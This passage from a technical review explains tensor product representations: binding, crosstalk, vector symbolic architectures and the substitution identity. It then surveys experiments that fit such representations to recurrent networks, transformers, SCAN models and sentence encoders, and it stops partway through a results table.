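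A simpler method is to multiply by the role vector itself. Multiplying AB by r<sub>1</sub> gives the left-hand column, [2.8, 2.6], which is A + 0.6B. The unwanted 0.6B is crosstalk, and its weight is the dot product of the two role vectors. (If role vectors differ in length, the weight is that dot product divided by the squared length of the role we are reading.) Because [2.8, 2.6] is closer to B than to A, a decoder that chose the nearest letter would give the wrong answer. Crosstalk disappears only when the role vectors are at right angles.

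We can also start from a filler and find its role. The vector [−0.2, 0.6] has a dot product of 1 with A and 0 with B. Multiplying the rows of AB by −0.2 and 0.6 and adding them gives [1, 0], the vector for the first position. If A occurred in both positions, the same operation would return r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>. One linear step can therefore check a structure with any number of positions for a symbol.

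### Local codes and graceful saturation

Many earlier neural network encodings are TPRs with simple vectors. NETtalk, a network from the 1980s that learned to pronounce written English, received seven letters at a time and had a separate unit for each letter in each position. The tensor product gives the same encoding if every filler vector and every role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Smolensky calls such an encoding purely local.

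In a semi-local code, only the role vectors have this form, so each role gets its own group of units and the filler's vector appears there unchanged. With r<sub>1</sub> = [1, 0] and r<sub>2</sub> = [0, 1], the matrix for AB would have A as its left column and B as its right column. Riley and Smolensky's circuit network used this design, with two units for each electrical quantity. The sum-and-difference code for pairs of letters is also a TPR, with the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 as fillers and the vectors [1, 1] and [1, −1] as roles.

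A linear map can turn any of these codes into another as long as their filler vectors and role vectors are linearly independent. If all later processing is linear, a network with a local code and one with a distributed code can therefore compute the same things. Smolensky noted that damage to a few units affects the two networks differently, that their usual learning rules can find different solutions, and that nonlinear units break the equivalence. Trained networks have nonlinear units, so two vectors that carry the same TPR up to a linear map may differ in what the next layer can easily compute from them.

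Local and semi-local codes can represent only a fixed number of roles. NETtalk, for example, had no units for an eighth letter. A distributed code degrades gradually as roles are added. Suppose we add a third letter, C, to the earlier example, in a position with the vector [0, 1]. Three vectors of two numbers cannot be linearly independent, and u<sub>1</sub> now returns A − 0.75C instead of A. The result is wrong, but the matrix still changes whenever any of the three letters changes. Smolensky calls this graceful saturation. Beyond some size, different structures can share a vector, but every filler still contributes to the sum.

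He also calculated how quickly crosstalk builds up when the role vectors are random, have length 1 and contain N numbers. The expected size of the crosstalk between two roles is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), which is 0.08 for N = 101 and 0.04 for N = 401. Halving the crosstalk therefore requires making N about four times as large. The expected crosstalk adds up to the size of the correct filler at about 13 bindings when N is 101, and at 26 when N is 401.

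Smolensky noted that this estimate is pessimistic because it adds the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs. If the fillers are unrelated and equally long, positive and negative errors mostly cancel, and the typical error becomes as long as the correct filler at about N bindings. All of these figures assume that the role vectors are used to read out the fillers. With proper unbinding vectors, the first N roles cause no crosstalk.

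### Trees and the growth of the vector

Sentences and formulas have parts within parts, which we can describe with a tree. In "cats chase dogs", the left branch is "cats" and the right branch is the phrase "chase dogs", which has two branches of its own. Each role is a path from the top of the tree, so "cats" has the role L (left), "chase" has RL (right, then left) and "dogs" has RR:

cats⊗r<sub>L</sub> + chase⊗r<sub>RL</sub> + dogs⊗r<sub>RR</sub>

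To extract the phrase, we need a linear map that turns r<sub>RL</sub> into r<sub>L</sub>, r<sub>RR</sub> into r<sub>R</sub>, and r<sub>L</sub> into zero. Such a map exists if the role vectors are linearly independent. Applying it to the roles in the sum leaves chase⊗r<sub>L</sub> + dogs⊗r<sub>R</sub>, which is the TPR of "chase dogs" as a separate tree. The map acts only on the roles, so it works for every sentence of this shape. Smolensky proved that three functions in the programming language Lisp correspond to linear maps on TPRs. Two of them return the left and right branches of a tree, and the third joins two trees into one.

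TPRs can become very large. A binary tree with up to ten levels of branching has 2,047 possible positions. If each position needs an independent role vector and each filler vector has 100 numbers, the TPR has 204,700 numbers. By comparison, the language models that McCoy and colleagues examined have vectors of 1,600 to 5,376 numbers.

We can also build the role vectors recursively, as the tensor product of one vector for each step, so that r<sub>RL</sub> is r<sub>R</sub>⊗r<sub>L</sub>. We need only two basic role vectors, and related positions get related vectors. But each extra level multiplies the number of entries by the length of a step vector. If each step vector has two numbers, a ten-level tree again needs 204,700 numbers in total.

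Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the past tense contains a small version of this construction. The vowel in "weed" has the role "between w and d". This role is itself a structure, so the vowel's representation is a product of three vectors, one for each sound. Each unit stands for a combination of three phonetic features. The full product needed so many units that Rumelhart and McClelland left many out.

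### Vector symbolic architectures

A family of codes called vector symbolic architectures avoids this growth by keeping the vector for a structure as short as the vectors for its elements. *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) traces the family back to Smolensky's tensor products. Its best-known member is Tony Plate's holographic reduced representation, from the early 1990s, which binds two vectors by circular convolution. For vectors of two numbers, the rule is

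[a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>] bound to [b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>] = [a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>2</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>1</sub>]

All four products on the right are entries of the outer product. The rule adds the two entries on each diagonal, so we can apply it to the finished matrix for AB and get [2.8 + 0.8, 2.4 + 2.6] = [3.6, 5.0]. The matrix for BA gives [5.2, 3.0]. For longer vectors, the rule adds entries along diagonals that wrap around the edge of the matrix. Adding fixed groups of entries is a linear operation, so a holographic reduced representation is a TPR followed by a linear map.

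The same reasoning covers much more than this one code. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, write binding in a general form:

c<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i,j</sub> P<sub>ijk</sub>a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>

Every number in the result is a weighted sum of the products a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>, which are the entries of the outer product, so the result is a linear function of the tensor product for any weights P. Different choices of P give circular convolution and the multiplication of complex numbers. Multiply-Add-Permute, also in this family, multiplies matching entries of the two vectors, so it keeps only the main diagonal of the outer product.

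McCoy and colleagues conclude that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of linearly transformed TPRs. This is not strictly true of versions that round the sum afterwards, such as binary codes that set each bit by majority vote. Because rounding isn't linear, a linearly transformed TPR can reproduce the binding in such a code but only approximate the final vector.

Compression makes fillers harder to recover accurately. Hiratani and Sompolinsky measured this loss for random vectors when the bound pair has no more dimensions than either of its members. With circular convolution, the mean squared error for a single pair is half of the filler's variance. They used numerical optimization to find a better rule, which reduces the error to a fifth. With many pairs in a heavily compressed vector, however, no binding rule of this form does much better than one with random weights.

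Users of these codes therefore keep a cleanup memory, a store of known vectors, and replace each noisy result with its closest match there. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) describes a version of Lisp that runs on holographic reduced representations with a cleanup memory and finite precision. Lisp is a complete programming language, so compressed representations can support complex symbolic computation, at least when a cleanup memory corrects the errors.

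### The form that researchers fit

A linearly transformed TPR adds a matrix W and an offset b:

W(Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>⊗r<sub>i</sub>) + b

Before applying W, we join the rows of the summed matrix end to end into one long vector. McCoy and colleagues include W partly for the practical reason that a network's vectors might have a prime length, such as 127, which a plain TPR could match only if the fillers or the roles were single numbers. Their more important reason is that two codes can be organized the same way but in coordinates that are rotated or stretched relative to each other, and W accounts for that difference.

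A good fit also cannot show which binding rule a network uses, because W can adjust to each one. If a network used circular convolution, the fit could reproduce its vectors with a W that adds up the appropriate diagonals of the outer product. If the network kept the full outer product, a different W would fit just as well. McCoy and colleagues accept this limit because they hypothesize only that networks multiply fillers with roles and add the results.

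The fitted vectors aren't unique either. If we double every filler vector and halve W, the output stays the same. More generally, we can apply any invertible linear map to the fillers and build its inverse into W. When a fit gives "cats" and "dogs" similar filler vectors, the similarity may therefore depend partly on which of the equivalent combinations of fillers and W the fit found.

Smolensky's guarantee of exact unbinding does not automatically extend to this form, because W can discard information. In the small example, circular convolution reduced four numbers to two, and infinitely many other matrices would also give [3.6, 5.0]. Zhang and McCoy faced this problem when they fitted TPRs of 4,096 numbers to network vectors of 256 numbers. They could often recover the larger TPR approximately, and suggested that real TPRs occupy only part of the space available to them. The size of their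 task supports this suggestion, since 20 possible symbols in 6 positions give 120 possible pairs, and sums of 120 matrices can fill at most 120 of the 4,096 dimensions.

### The substitution identity

However we choose the vectors, W and b, a linearly transformed TPR has to satisfy certain equations. Take the strings QMZ, QS, VS and VMZ, with roles counted from the left. Write Q<sub>1</sub> for the contribution of Q in first position, which is W(Q⊗r<sub>1</sub>), and similarly for the others:

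- TPR(QMZ) = Q<sub>1</sub> + M<sub>2</sub> + Z<sub>3</sub> + b
- TPR(QS) = Q<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub> + b
- TPR(VS) = V<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub> + b

If we subtract the second line from the first and add the third, Q<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> cancel and one b remains. What is left is V<sub>1</sub> + M<sub>2</sub> + Z<sub>3</sub> + b, so

TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS) = TPR(VMZ)

Replacing Q with V in the first position changes the vector by the same amount whatever else is in the string. The coffee example violated this condition. Zhang and McCoy use the same cancellation to explain why some networks support analogies of the form "king minus man plus woman is close to queen".

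The identity is a strong constraint. There are 17,576 three-letter strings over an alphabet of 26. If TPRs with left-to-right roles fit the network's vectors for them exactly, the vectors of 76 suitably chosen strings determine those of the other 17,500. If the fit is approximate, and each of the four network vectors in the identity lies within a distance ε of its fitted TPR, the two sides differ by at most 4ε.

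The result also depends on the roles. If a network counts from the right, Q is third in QMZ but second in QS, so its two contributions need not cancel. Strings of equal length avoid this problem. For example, QMZ − QST + VST = VMZ holds whichever end the network counts from. An experiment that compares only strings of equal length therefore cannot show which end that is. If a letter's role were its neighbours, even this equation would usually fail, because Q comes before M in QMZ but before S in QST.

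The identity can also hold for a network with less structure than one would expect from a TPR. It holds if the network ignores order and just adds up letter vectors, in which case QMZ and ZMQ get the same vector. It also holds if each letter has a separate, unrelated vector for each position, which a TPR can reproduce with one-hot vectors (a single 1 and otherwise zeros). The identity tests whether the pairs contribute independently of each other, but it doesn't show that the network builds each pair from a reusable filler and a reusable role.

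Smolensky had already found a simple form of the identity in 1990, while studying which associations a network can learn. For the strings ax, bx, ay and by, the identity is ax − bx − ay + by = 0. He concluded that a single unit that only computes a weighted sum cannot output 1 for ax and by and 0 for bx and ay, whatever its weights. By the identity, its outputs for ax and by must have the same total as its outputs for bx and ay, but the required totals are 2 and 0.

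When vectors combine letters freely, a purely linear process cannot treat each combination as a special case. Language has many special cases, such as idioms, whose meanings do not follow from their words. To handle them, a network with TPRs would need nonlinear units or an additional term in the vector for the combination as a whole. This term would appear as error when a TPR is fitted to the network's vectors.

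### Computing with tensor products

Linear maps are nevertheless enough for many operations on structures. For example, the matrix with rows [0.6, 0.8] and [0.8, −0.6] exchanges r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, so multiplying by it reverses any two-letter string, as changing one sign did in the sum-and-difference code. If we multiply the matrix for AB by it, the top row becomes [2.8 × 0.6 + 2.4 × 0.8, 2.8 × 0.8 − 2.4 × 0.6] = [3.6, 0.8] and the bottom row becomes [2.2, 1.6], which gives the matrix for BA.

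A linear map can also remove the first item from a list by sending r<sub>1</sub> to zero and every other role vector to the one before it. To add an item at the front, we apply a map that shifts each role vector to the next one, then add the new item bound to r<sub>1</sub>. Smolensky presented these maps as descriptions of how patterns of activity relate to each other, and did not expect a network to carry them out one after another like the steps of a program.

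Transformers also contain a computation with the same form as binding and unbinding. In an attention head, each earlier token supplies a key vector k<sub>i</sub> and a value vector v<sub>i</sub>, while the current token supplies a query vector q. The head compares the query with every key and returns a weighted sum of the values. In a simplified version called linear attention, each weight is just the dot product of the key and the query, so the output is

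Σ<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>(k<sub>i</sub>·q) = (Σ<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub>⊗k<sub>i</sub>)q

The sum in brackets on the right is a TPR with values as fillers and keys as roles, and the query does the unbinding. In 1990 Smolensky made a similar observation about an older kind of memory, in which a network stores associations by adding the products of paired activities to its connection weights. In 2021 Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber connected the memory of transformers with TPRs. McCoy and colleagues suggest that this connection could help explain how networks produce and use TPRs, since most networks have no component that computes a tensor product of fillers and roles.

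Linear attention has the same crosstalk as any other TPR. If A and B are values with the keys r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, the query r<sub>1</sub> returns A + 0.6B. Standard attention reduces the crosstalk by exponentiating the dot products and scaling the results to add up to 1. If we first multiply the dot products 1 and 0.6 by 10, for example, the weights become 0.98 and 0.02, and the output is about [1.04, 1.98], which is close to A. But this output isn't a fixed matrix multiplied by the query, so the equation above doesn't apply exactly to standard transformers. The equation also describes a sum over many tokens, while researchers have fitted TPRs to the vectors at single tokens, which could have a quite different form.

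In 2025 Smolensky and colleagues showed that an algorithm based on TPRs could explain in-context learning, the ability of a language model to learn a task from examples in its prompt without a change to its weights. McCoy and colleagues describe this as a theoretical demonstration of what transformers could achieve. The demonstration does not show whether training leads a transformer to use such an algorithm.

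Researchers have also built TPRs into networks, usually to help the networks combine familiar parts in new ways. McCoy and colleagues list examples for question answering, mathematics problems, summarization and translation. Because the designers supply the tensor product, these networks are not evidence that a standard network would learn to represent structures this way.

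## Fitting tensor products to small networks trained on list tasks

Copying or reversing a list requires a network to keep track of order, so if a tensor product representation (TPR) fits the network badly, the reason cannot be that the task didn't require structure. This makes list tasks a good first test of whether networks learn TPRs on their own.

### An early search by hand

As far as McCoy and colleagues know, Monner and Reggia were the first to look for role-filler codes that a network had learned, in *Emergent latent symbol systems in recurrent neural networks* (2013). Their network processed scenes and sentences rather than lists. It received facts about a scene of two to four objects, such as "object L1 is small", in random order. It then received a sentence about the scene, one speech sound at a time, and answered questions such as which objects the sentence had called small pyramids.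 Monner and Reggia trained 20 copies and tested each on 100 new scenes and sentences. On average, a copy answered every question correctly in about 95 of the 100 trials.

The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that multiply the signals passing through them. Monner and Reggia inspected the activations and found that some gates stayed close to 1 throughout every trial. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so they removed these gates. They kept removing components as long as the smaller network could still learn the task from scratch. The final version was about a third of the original size and got 1,895 of 2,000 trials right, compared with 1,903 for the full network.

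When this small version processes a fact like "object L1 is small", the word "small" produces one pattern and L1 another. A layer of gates multiplies the two patterns entry by entry, and the memory cells add the product to a running total. This is the binding rule of Multiply-Add-Permute, so the total is a compressed TPR, apart from a final step that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.

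The evidence has limits. An LSTM can multiply and add by design, so training only had to put them to use. The network also did not use word order, which rarely mattered for its task. The analysis relied on the structure of one particular network, so it would be hard to repeat on a different architecture.

### The fitting method

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, introduced a method that requires no knowledge of the wiring. They called the fitted model a Tensor Product Decomposition Network, or TPDN. The procedure has five steps:

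1. Train the target network on its task, freeze its weights, and record the encoder's vector for each list.
2. Choose a role scheme, which turns each list into a set of filler-role pairs.
3. Starting from random values, adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to minimize the mean squared error between W(Σ f⊗r) + b and the recorded vectors.
4. For lists left out of the training, feed the fitted vector to the target network's decoder in place of the real one, without any further training.
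5. Count how often the decoder produces the entire correct output. This proportion is the substitution accuracy.

The last step is strict because one wrong letter makes the whole output count as wrong. If a fit led the decoder to get each of six letters right 90% of the time, and the errors were independent, the substitution accuracy would be only 53%.

The researcher's hypothesis enters in the second step. For the list Q M Z, the main role schemes assign these roles:

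| Role scheme | Q | M | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third |
| Right-to-left | third from the end | second from the end | last |
| Bidirectional | first of three | second of three | third of three |
| Wickelroles | between the left edge and M | between Q and Z | between M and the right edge |
| Bag of words | present | present | present |

Wickelroles, named after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren, define each item's role by its neighbours, as Rumelhart and McClelland did in their model of the past tense. The bag-of-words scheme gives every item the same role, and so represents the hypothesis that the network ignores order.

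A bidirectional role combines an item's distances from both ends of the list, so it changes with the list's length. A good fit therefore supports the substitution identity only for lists of equal length, as with right-to-left roles.

Bidirectional roles can also reproduce the simpler schemes. If "first of two", "first of three" and so on all have the same vector, the scheme becomes left-to-right. A bidirectional fit should therefore do at least as well as either one-directional fit, so its success does not show that the network encodes position from both ends. The one-directional scores are more informative about whether it does.

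### Whether the linear map does the work

The fit includes W to adjust the length of the vector and to allow for rotated or stretched coordinates. McCoy and colleagues compare it to the constant that converts metres to feet. But W also contains most of the fit's adjustable numbers. In their experiments on letter lists, fillers and roles had 20 numbers each, and W reduced the 400 numbers of the TPR to the 64 of the target network. With 26 letters and 21 bidirectional roles, the fit has about 26,600 adjustable numbers, of which 25,600 belong to W, so a sceptic might suspect that W could make almost anything fit.

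It cannot, because the same W applies to every list and acts only on the finished sum. Any equation that holds between TPRs before the map, such as the substitution identity, still holds after it. The recorded vectors for the 50,000 training lists also contain 3.2 million numbers, and the fit has far too few parameters to memorize them.

The 2018 experiments by McCoy and colleagues agree with this. They fitted a tensor product representation to a network that reversed lists of digits, using right-to-left roles, filler vectors of ten numbers and role vectors of six. Substitution accuracy was 0.99 with the map W and 0.0002 without it. The map was necessary, but it did not make up for a poor choice of roles, since left-to-right roles with their own W reached only about 0.05.

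Their tests also agree with Smolensky's condition that role vectors must be linearly independent for exact unbinding. The lists had up to six digits, so there were six right-to-left roles, and their vectors needed at least six numbers each to be linearly independent. When the researchers shortened the role vectors to five, four and three numbers, accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.67, 0.37 and 0.14, even though they lengthened the filler vectors to keep the TPR at 60 numbers.

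Other binding rules sometimes worked equally well. Multiplying 60-dimensional fillers and roles entry by entry gave a substitution accuracy of 0.99, with about a fifth as many parameters as the standard tensor product fit. Circular convolution reached 0.96 with right-to-left roles but only 0.07 with bidirectional ones. Bidirectional roles can imitate right-to-left roles, so a solution at least as good must have existed, but training failed to find it. Low substitution accuracy can therefore result from either failed training or a wrong hypothesis.

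### Digit lists and the effect of the task

In the main 2018 experiments, the target networks processed lists of one to six digits. The simplest design had an encoder that read left to right and a decoder that wrote left to right. McCoy and colleagues trained such networks on four tasks, including interleaving and sorting. Interleaving takes items alternately from the two ends of the list, so 4, 3, 6, 5, 1, 3 becomes 4, 3, 3, 1, 6, 5. Sorting puts the digits in ascending order. The table gives the average substitution accuracy over five networks per task. In the "tree" column, the roles are positions in a branching structure.

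| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Tree | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The encoder had the same design in every row, so the differences come from the task. Positions counted from the left fit best for copying, positions counted from the right fit best for reversing, and interleaving required both. Sorting does not depend on the order of the input, and a bag of words fit almost as well there as any other scheme. The sorting result is an important control because it shows that the method does not find order in every network.

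The researchers also tried bidirectional and tree-based encoders and decoders. The bidirectional ones combined a left-to-right network with a right-to-left network. The tree-based ones worked along the branches of a tree whose shape depended on the digits' values. A fixed procedure built the tree by repeatedly joining the smallest digit to its right-hand neighbour, which then stood for the pair. In 5239, for example, 2 joins 3, that pair joins 9, and 5 joins last. A digit that came second in two lists could therefore have a different place in each tree.

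The researchers had expected the roles to match the architecture, and for the tree-based networks they did. On copying, tree roles reached 0.96 and no other scheme exceeded 0.10. No scheme worked for the fully bidirectional network, where the best reached 0.18. That network copied only 83% of lists correctly, so the researchers suggested that it might never have learned a robust code, though it might also have used roles they had not tried or something other than a TPR.

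When they paired each type of encoder with each type of decoder, the decoder largely determined which roles fitted. The clearest case is a left-to-right encoder with a tree-based decoder, where tree roles reached 0.88 on copying and the next best scheme reached 0.11. This encoder never received the tree, so it must have learned to infer each digit's place in the tree from the digits alone. The decoder probably has this influence because the encoder learns only from the decoder's errors, which push it towards producing vectors in a form the decoder can use.

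The full results are less favourable to TPRs than the table above. There were 27 combinations of three encoders, three decoders and the three tasks that depend on order, and the best of the six role schemes exceeded 0.9 in only eight. Seven of these had a left-to-right decoder, and the other was the tree-based network on copying.

Poor performance on the task does not explain all the failures. A left-to-right encoder with a bidirectional decoder copied 95% of lists correctly, yet no scheme fitted it better than 0.40. Too few dimensions may be part of the reason. A bidirectional decoder first reduced the 60-number vector to 30 numbers. If every digit needed a separate direction in each of six positions, the code would occupy 54 dimensions, which fit into 60 but not into 30. The network might then have to combine its digits in some way other than a simple sum. Nobody tested this explanation,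 and these networks remain the best evidence that a network can handle order without a TPR that the researchers could find.

### Learning the roles from the network

All of these fits depended on someone guessing the right roles. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) replaced the guess with a second network, ROLE, that assigns the roles. The paper also used the method's current names, DISCOVER for the task of finding such an approximation and Tensor Product Encoder for the fitted model.

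The target network performed SCAN, a task that requires translating commands into sequences of actions. "Jump opposite left" means turn left twice and then jump. In "jump left after walk twice", the walking comes first, so the two parts have to switch order. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat whatever comes before them in their part of the command. Soulos and colleagues trained a recurrent network that compressed each command into 100 numbers and translated 98.5% of the test commands correctly.

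ROLE reads the command with an LSTM and gives each word a set of weights over 50 role vectors. The word's role is the weighted average of those vectors:

r<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> a<sub>tk</sub>v<sub>k</sub>

Here v<sub>k</sub> is the k-th role vector and a<sub>tk</sub> is its weight for word t. The weights for each word add up to 1. ROLE learns the weights together with the fillers, the role vectors, W and b. Penalties push each word towards a single role and discourage two words in the same command from sharing a role.

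With these weighted averages, substitution accuracy was 94.8%. The best hand-designed scheme, Wickelroles, reached 44.0%, and none of the others exceeded 11%. If the researchers had tested only the hand-designed schemes, they might well have concluded that the network had no such structure.

The 94.8% calls for some caution because ROLE makes the hypothesis much more flexible. Its LSTM reads the whole command, so a blended role vector could carry information about the other words, in which case the sum would not consist of separate constituents. Soulos and colleagues therefore also tested discrete roles. When they replaced each blend with its most heavily weighted role, accuracy fell to 81.7%, but that fit had never been trained with discrete roles. A new fit trained with the discrete roles as fixed labels reached 92.4%. This figure is more convincing because a label from a short list can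 carry little information about the rest of the command.

ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles, and the researchers interpreted those 16 by hand. Role 30 occurs only with the word "and". Role 17 occurs only in commands that contain "after", usually with "after" itself as the filler. The decoder could use these two roles to determine whether a command has two parts and whether to swap them. In commands with "after", role 8 holds the last word of the first part and role 46 holds the last word of the second. These positions are useful because "twice" or "thrice" always comes last in its part.

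Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules that predict the role that ROLE assigns to each word. The rules match ROLE on every word in 98.7% of the 20,910 possible commands, including commands that were not used to write the rules. The commands contain 151,688 words in total, so 47 rules are a large simplification.

The rules are also rather strange. In "run after jump opposite right thrice", "jump" has role 10 and "opposite" has role 17, but if "thrice" becomes "twice", the two words swap roles. Changing the last word thus alters the contributions of two earlier words, much as coffee's contribution depended on its container in Smolensky's example. The words still have constituents of a kind, but the role assignments now account for part of the interaction between them.

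Soulos and colleagues suggested that such a convoluted scheme might explain why networks like this one often fail on new kinds of SCAN commands. This remains a hypothesis because they did not compare the network with one that generalizes better. They also edited single constituents and checked the resulting actions, which tests more directly whether the decoder uses those constituents.

### Letter lists in four architectures

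The digit and SCAN experiments covered only recurrent networks. McCoy and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments in 2026, building on preliminary work in McCoy's 2022 dissertation. They used lists of one to six letters and trained four architectures on three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving. They trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and task, then fitted all 120 networks with each of five role schemes.

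Bidirectional roles worked in every case, with average substitution accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations and 0.973 in the other. The bag of words failed throughout. The one-directional schemes mostly followed the pattern of the digit experiments, with left-to-right roles better for copying and right-to-left roles better for reversing.

The four architectures do not provide equally strong evidence:

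- **Recurrent networks.** These were GRUs, the same type as in the digit experiments. A GRU updates its vector through one nonlinear step per letter, and nothing in the design forces the final result to be a sum of separate contributions. For the reversing GRUs, the worst of the ten bidirectional fits still reached 99.98%.
- **Multi-layer perceptrons.** These simple layered networks receive all six positions at once, with blanks after the end of a short list. Their first linear layers necessarily produce a sum of one contribution per letter and position, which is already a linearly transformed TPR. The fitted vector comes one step later, after a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The good fit shows that this step did little damage, but the design supplied most of the structure.
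- **Standard transformers.** The encoder produces one vector per letter and the decoder can consult all of them. The researchers fitted each vector as a single filler-role pair, so there was no sum to test. They acknowledged that such vectors might reveal little about how a transformer packs several items together.
- **Bottleneck transformers.** McCoy and colleagues designed this variant to address that problem. Its decoder can see only the vector at the first position, which must therefore hold the whole list. The reversing version produced the lowest average, 0.973.

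The recurrent networks and bottleneck transformers are thus the important cases. They combine information in very different ways, and both produced vectors that a sum of pairs can replace almost without loss. The 2026 experiments extend the finding to more encoders, but they did not include the bidirectional and tree-based decoders that accounted for most of the exceptions in 2018, so they do not explain those exceptions.

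### Alphabetizing

McCoy and colleagues repeated the sorting control by training the same four architectures to put letters in alphabetical order. Average accuracy was 0.973 for the multi-layer perceptrons and above 0.99 for the others. The bag of words gave at least a reasonable fit in every case, in sharp contrast to the tasks that depend on order. Bidirectional roles still fit better for most architectures, so the vectors seem to keep some information about order that the task does not require.

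The researchers added an alphabetical role scheme, in which a letter's role is its place in the sorted list. Even so, some of the best fits were clearly imperfect:

| Architecture | Best role scheme | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | Alphabetical | 0.979 |
| GRU | Wickelroles | 0.935 |
| Standard transformer | Alphabetical | 0.871 |
| Bottleneck transformer | Wickelroles | 0.979 |

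McCoy and colleagues suggest that the networks might only approximate a TPR, or might implement one exactly with roles that nobody tried, perhaps ones that combine position, neighbours and alphabetical rank. The second explanation is plausible because hand-designed role schemes failed on SCAN while learned roles succeeded. Until someone runs ROLE on the alphabetizing networks, we can't treat 0.871 as a measure of how far the transformer departs from a TPR.

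### The number of roles

A scheme with more roles has more vectors to adjust, so it might fit better for that reason alone. In the 2026 experiments, lists of one to six letters had 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 bidirectional roles. There were 27 × 27 = 729 wickelroles, because each neighbour can be any of 26 letters or the edge of the list. Bidirectional roles still fit better in all twelve combinations of architecture and task that depend on order.

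McCoy and colleagues point out that Wickelroles cannot distinguish some lists, such as AABAAA and AAABAA. Such pairs are rare among random lists, so they explain little of the difference. A more serious problem is that each role vector had only 20 numbers, so 729 of them cannot be linearly independent, whereas 21 can come very close. Crosstalk may have worsened the results for Wickelroles, and longer vectors would have reduced it.

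The comparison between left-to-right and right-to-left roles avoids both problems. Each scheme has six roles and identifies every list uniquely, and the fits have the same number of adjustable values. The number of roles therefore cannot explain why one scheme scored 0.87 on the digit-copying networks and the other 0.11.

High substitution accuracy, like the substitution identity, shows that the pairs combine by addition, but not that the network builds each pair from reusable parts. Only tests on pairs left out of the fit's training data can show whether it does.

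### Substitution accuracy and R²

Substitution accuracy measures behaviour, and it can be nearly perfect when the fitted vectors are noticeably different from the real ones. Zhang and McCoy reported both kinds of measurement for three types of recurrent network that copied or reversed lists of six symbols. Average substitution accuracy was 99.97%. The average R², the share of the variation in the network's vectors that the fit reproduces, was 0.9385. Formally,

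R² = 1 − Σ‖E − Ê‖² / Σ‖E − Ē‖²

where E is the real vector for a list, Ê is the fitted vector, Ē is the average of the real vectors, and the sums run over all lists. The fit therefore missed about 6% of the variation, and the decoder almost never produced a wrong list as a result.

A fit can have a high R² and poor substitution accuracy, or the reverse. Consider a vector of two independent numbers, where the first is equally likely to be 10 or −10, the second is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the decoder uses only the second. A fit that reproduces the first number and sets the second to zero has an R² of 100/101, or about 0.99, but its substitution accuracy is no better than chance. A fit that does the opposite has an R² of about 0.01 and perfect substitution accuracy. This happens because R² gives the most weight to whatever varies most, while substitution accuracy depends only on differences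 that change the decoder's output.

As a test of whether a network has constituents, substitution accuracy usefully ignores variation that plays no part in the task, but it also hides small interactions. A decoder picks the symbol with the highest score, so an error that reduces the correct symbol's lead from 5 to 3 leaves the output unchanged. Constituents could therefore influence each other slightly in every list, and substitution accuracy could still be 99.97%.

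The size of the vectors may explain the missing 6% of the variance. Each vector had 256 numbers, but a sum of contributions from 20 symbols in six positions can vary in at most 6 × 19 = 114 dimensions. This left room for activity that no such sum could reproduce and that the network's decoder might ignore, like the bouncing switch in Touretzky's thermostat. The remainder could also come from slight interactions between the symbols. R² alone cannot distinguish these explanations because it measures only the size of the remainder. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the error for a symbol in a given position changes systematically with the other symbols in the list.

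## Fitting tensor products to sentence encoders and language models

Networks that learn from ordinary text may need less structure than the list networks did. Reversing a list requires keeping track of order, but a network can often judge whether a film review is favourable from its words without using their order. Researchers also have less guidance about which roles to use, because a sentence has at least two plausible sets, one based on word order and the other on positions in a syntactic tree.

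### Four sentence encoders

In their 2018 paper, McCoy and colleagues also fitted TPRs to four sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into one vector. InferSent and SPINN were trained on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Skip-thought was trained to predict the sentence before or after a given one, and the Stanford sentiment model was trained to rate film reviews. SPINN and the sentiment model combine words along the branches of a syntactic tree, while InferSent and Skip-thought read them in sequence.

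Natural text required some changes to the method. Learning a vector for each word from scratch worked poorly, so the researchers kept each encoder's own word vectors and adjusted them only through a learned linear map. They dropped Wickelroles because a vocabulary of V words has about V² possible pairs of neighbours. The encoders had no decoder to reconstruct the sentence, so the researchers trained simple classifiers on the real vectors for four standard tasks. They then froze the classifiers and counted how often each gave the same answer for the fitted vector as for the real one.

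On three of the tasks (sentiment, paraphrase and similarity of meaning), the choice of roles made little difference. For InferSent, average agreement was 0.77 with a bag of words and 0.78 or 0.79 with every other scheme. Only natural language inference separated the schemes:

| Role scheme | InferSent | Skip-thought | Sentiment model | SPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
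| Right-to-left | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
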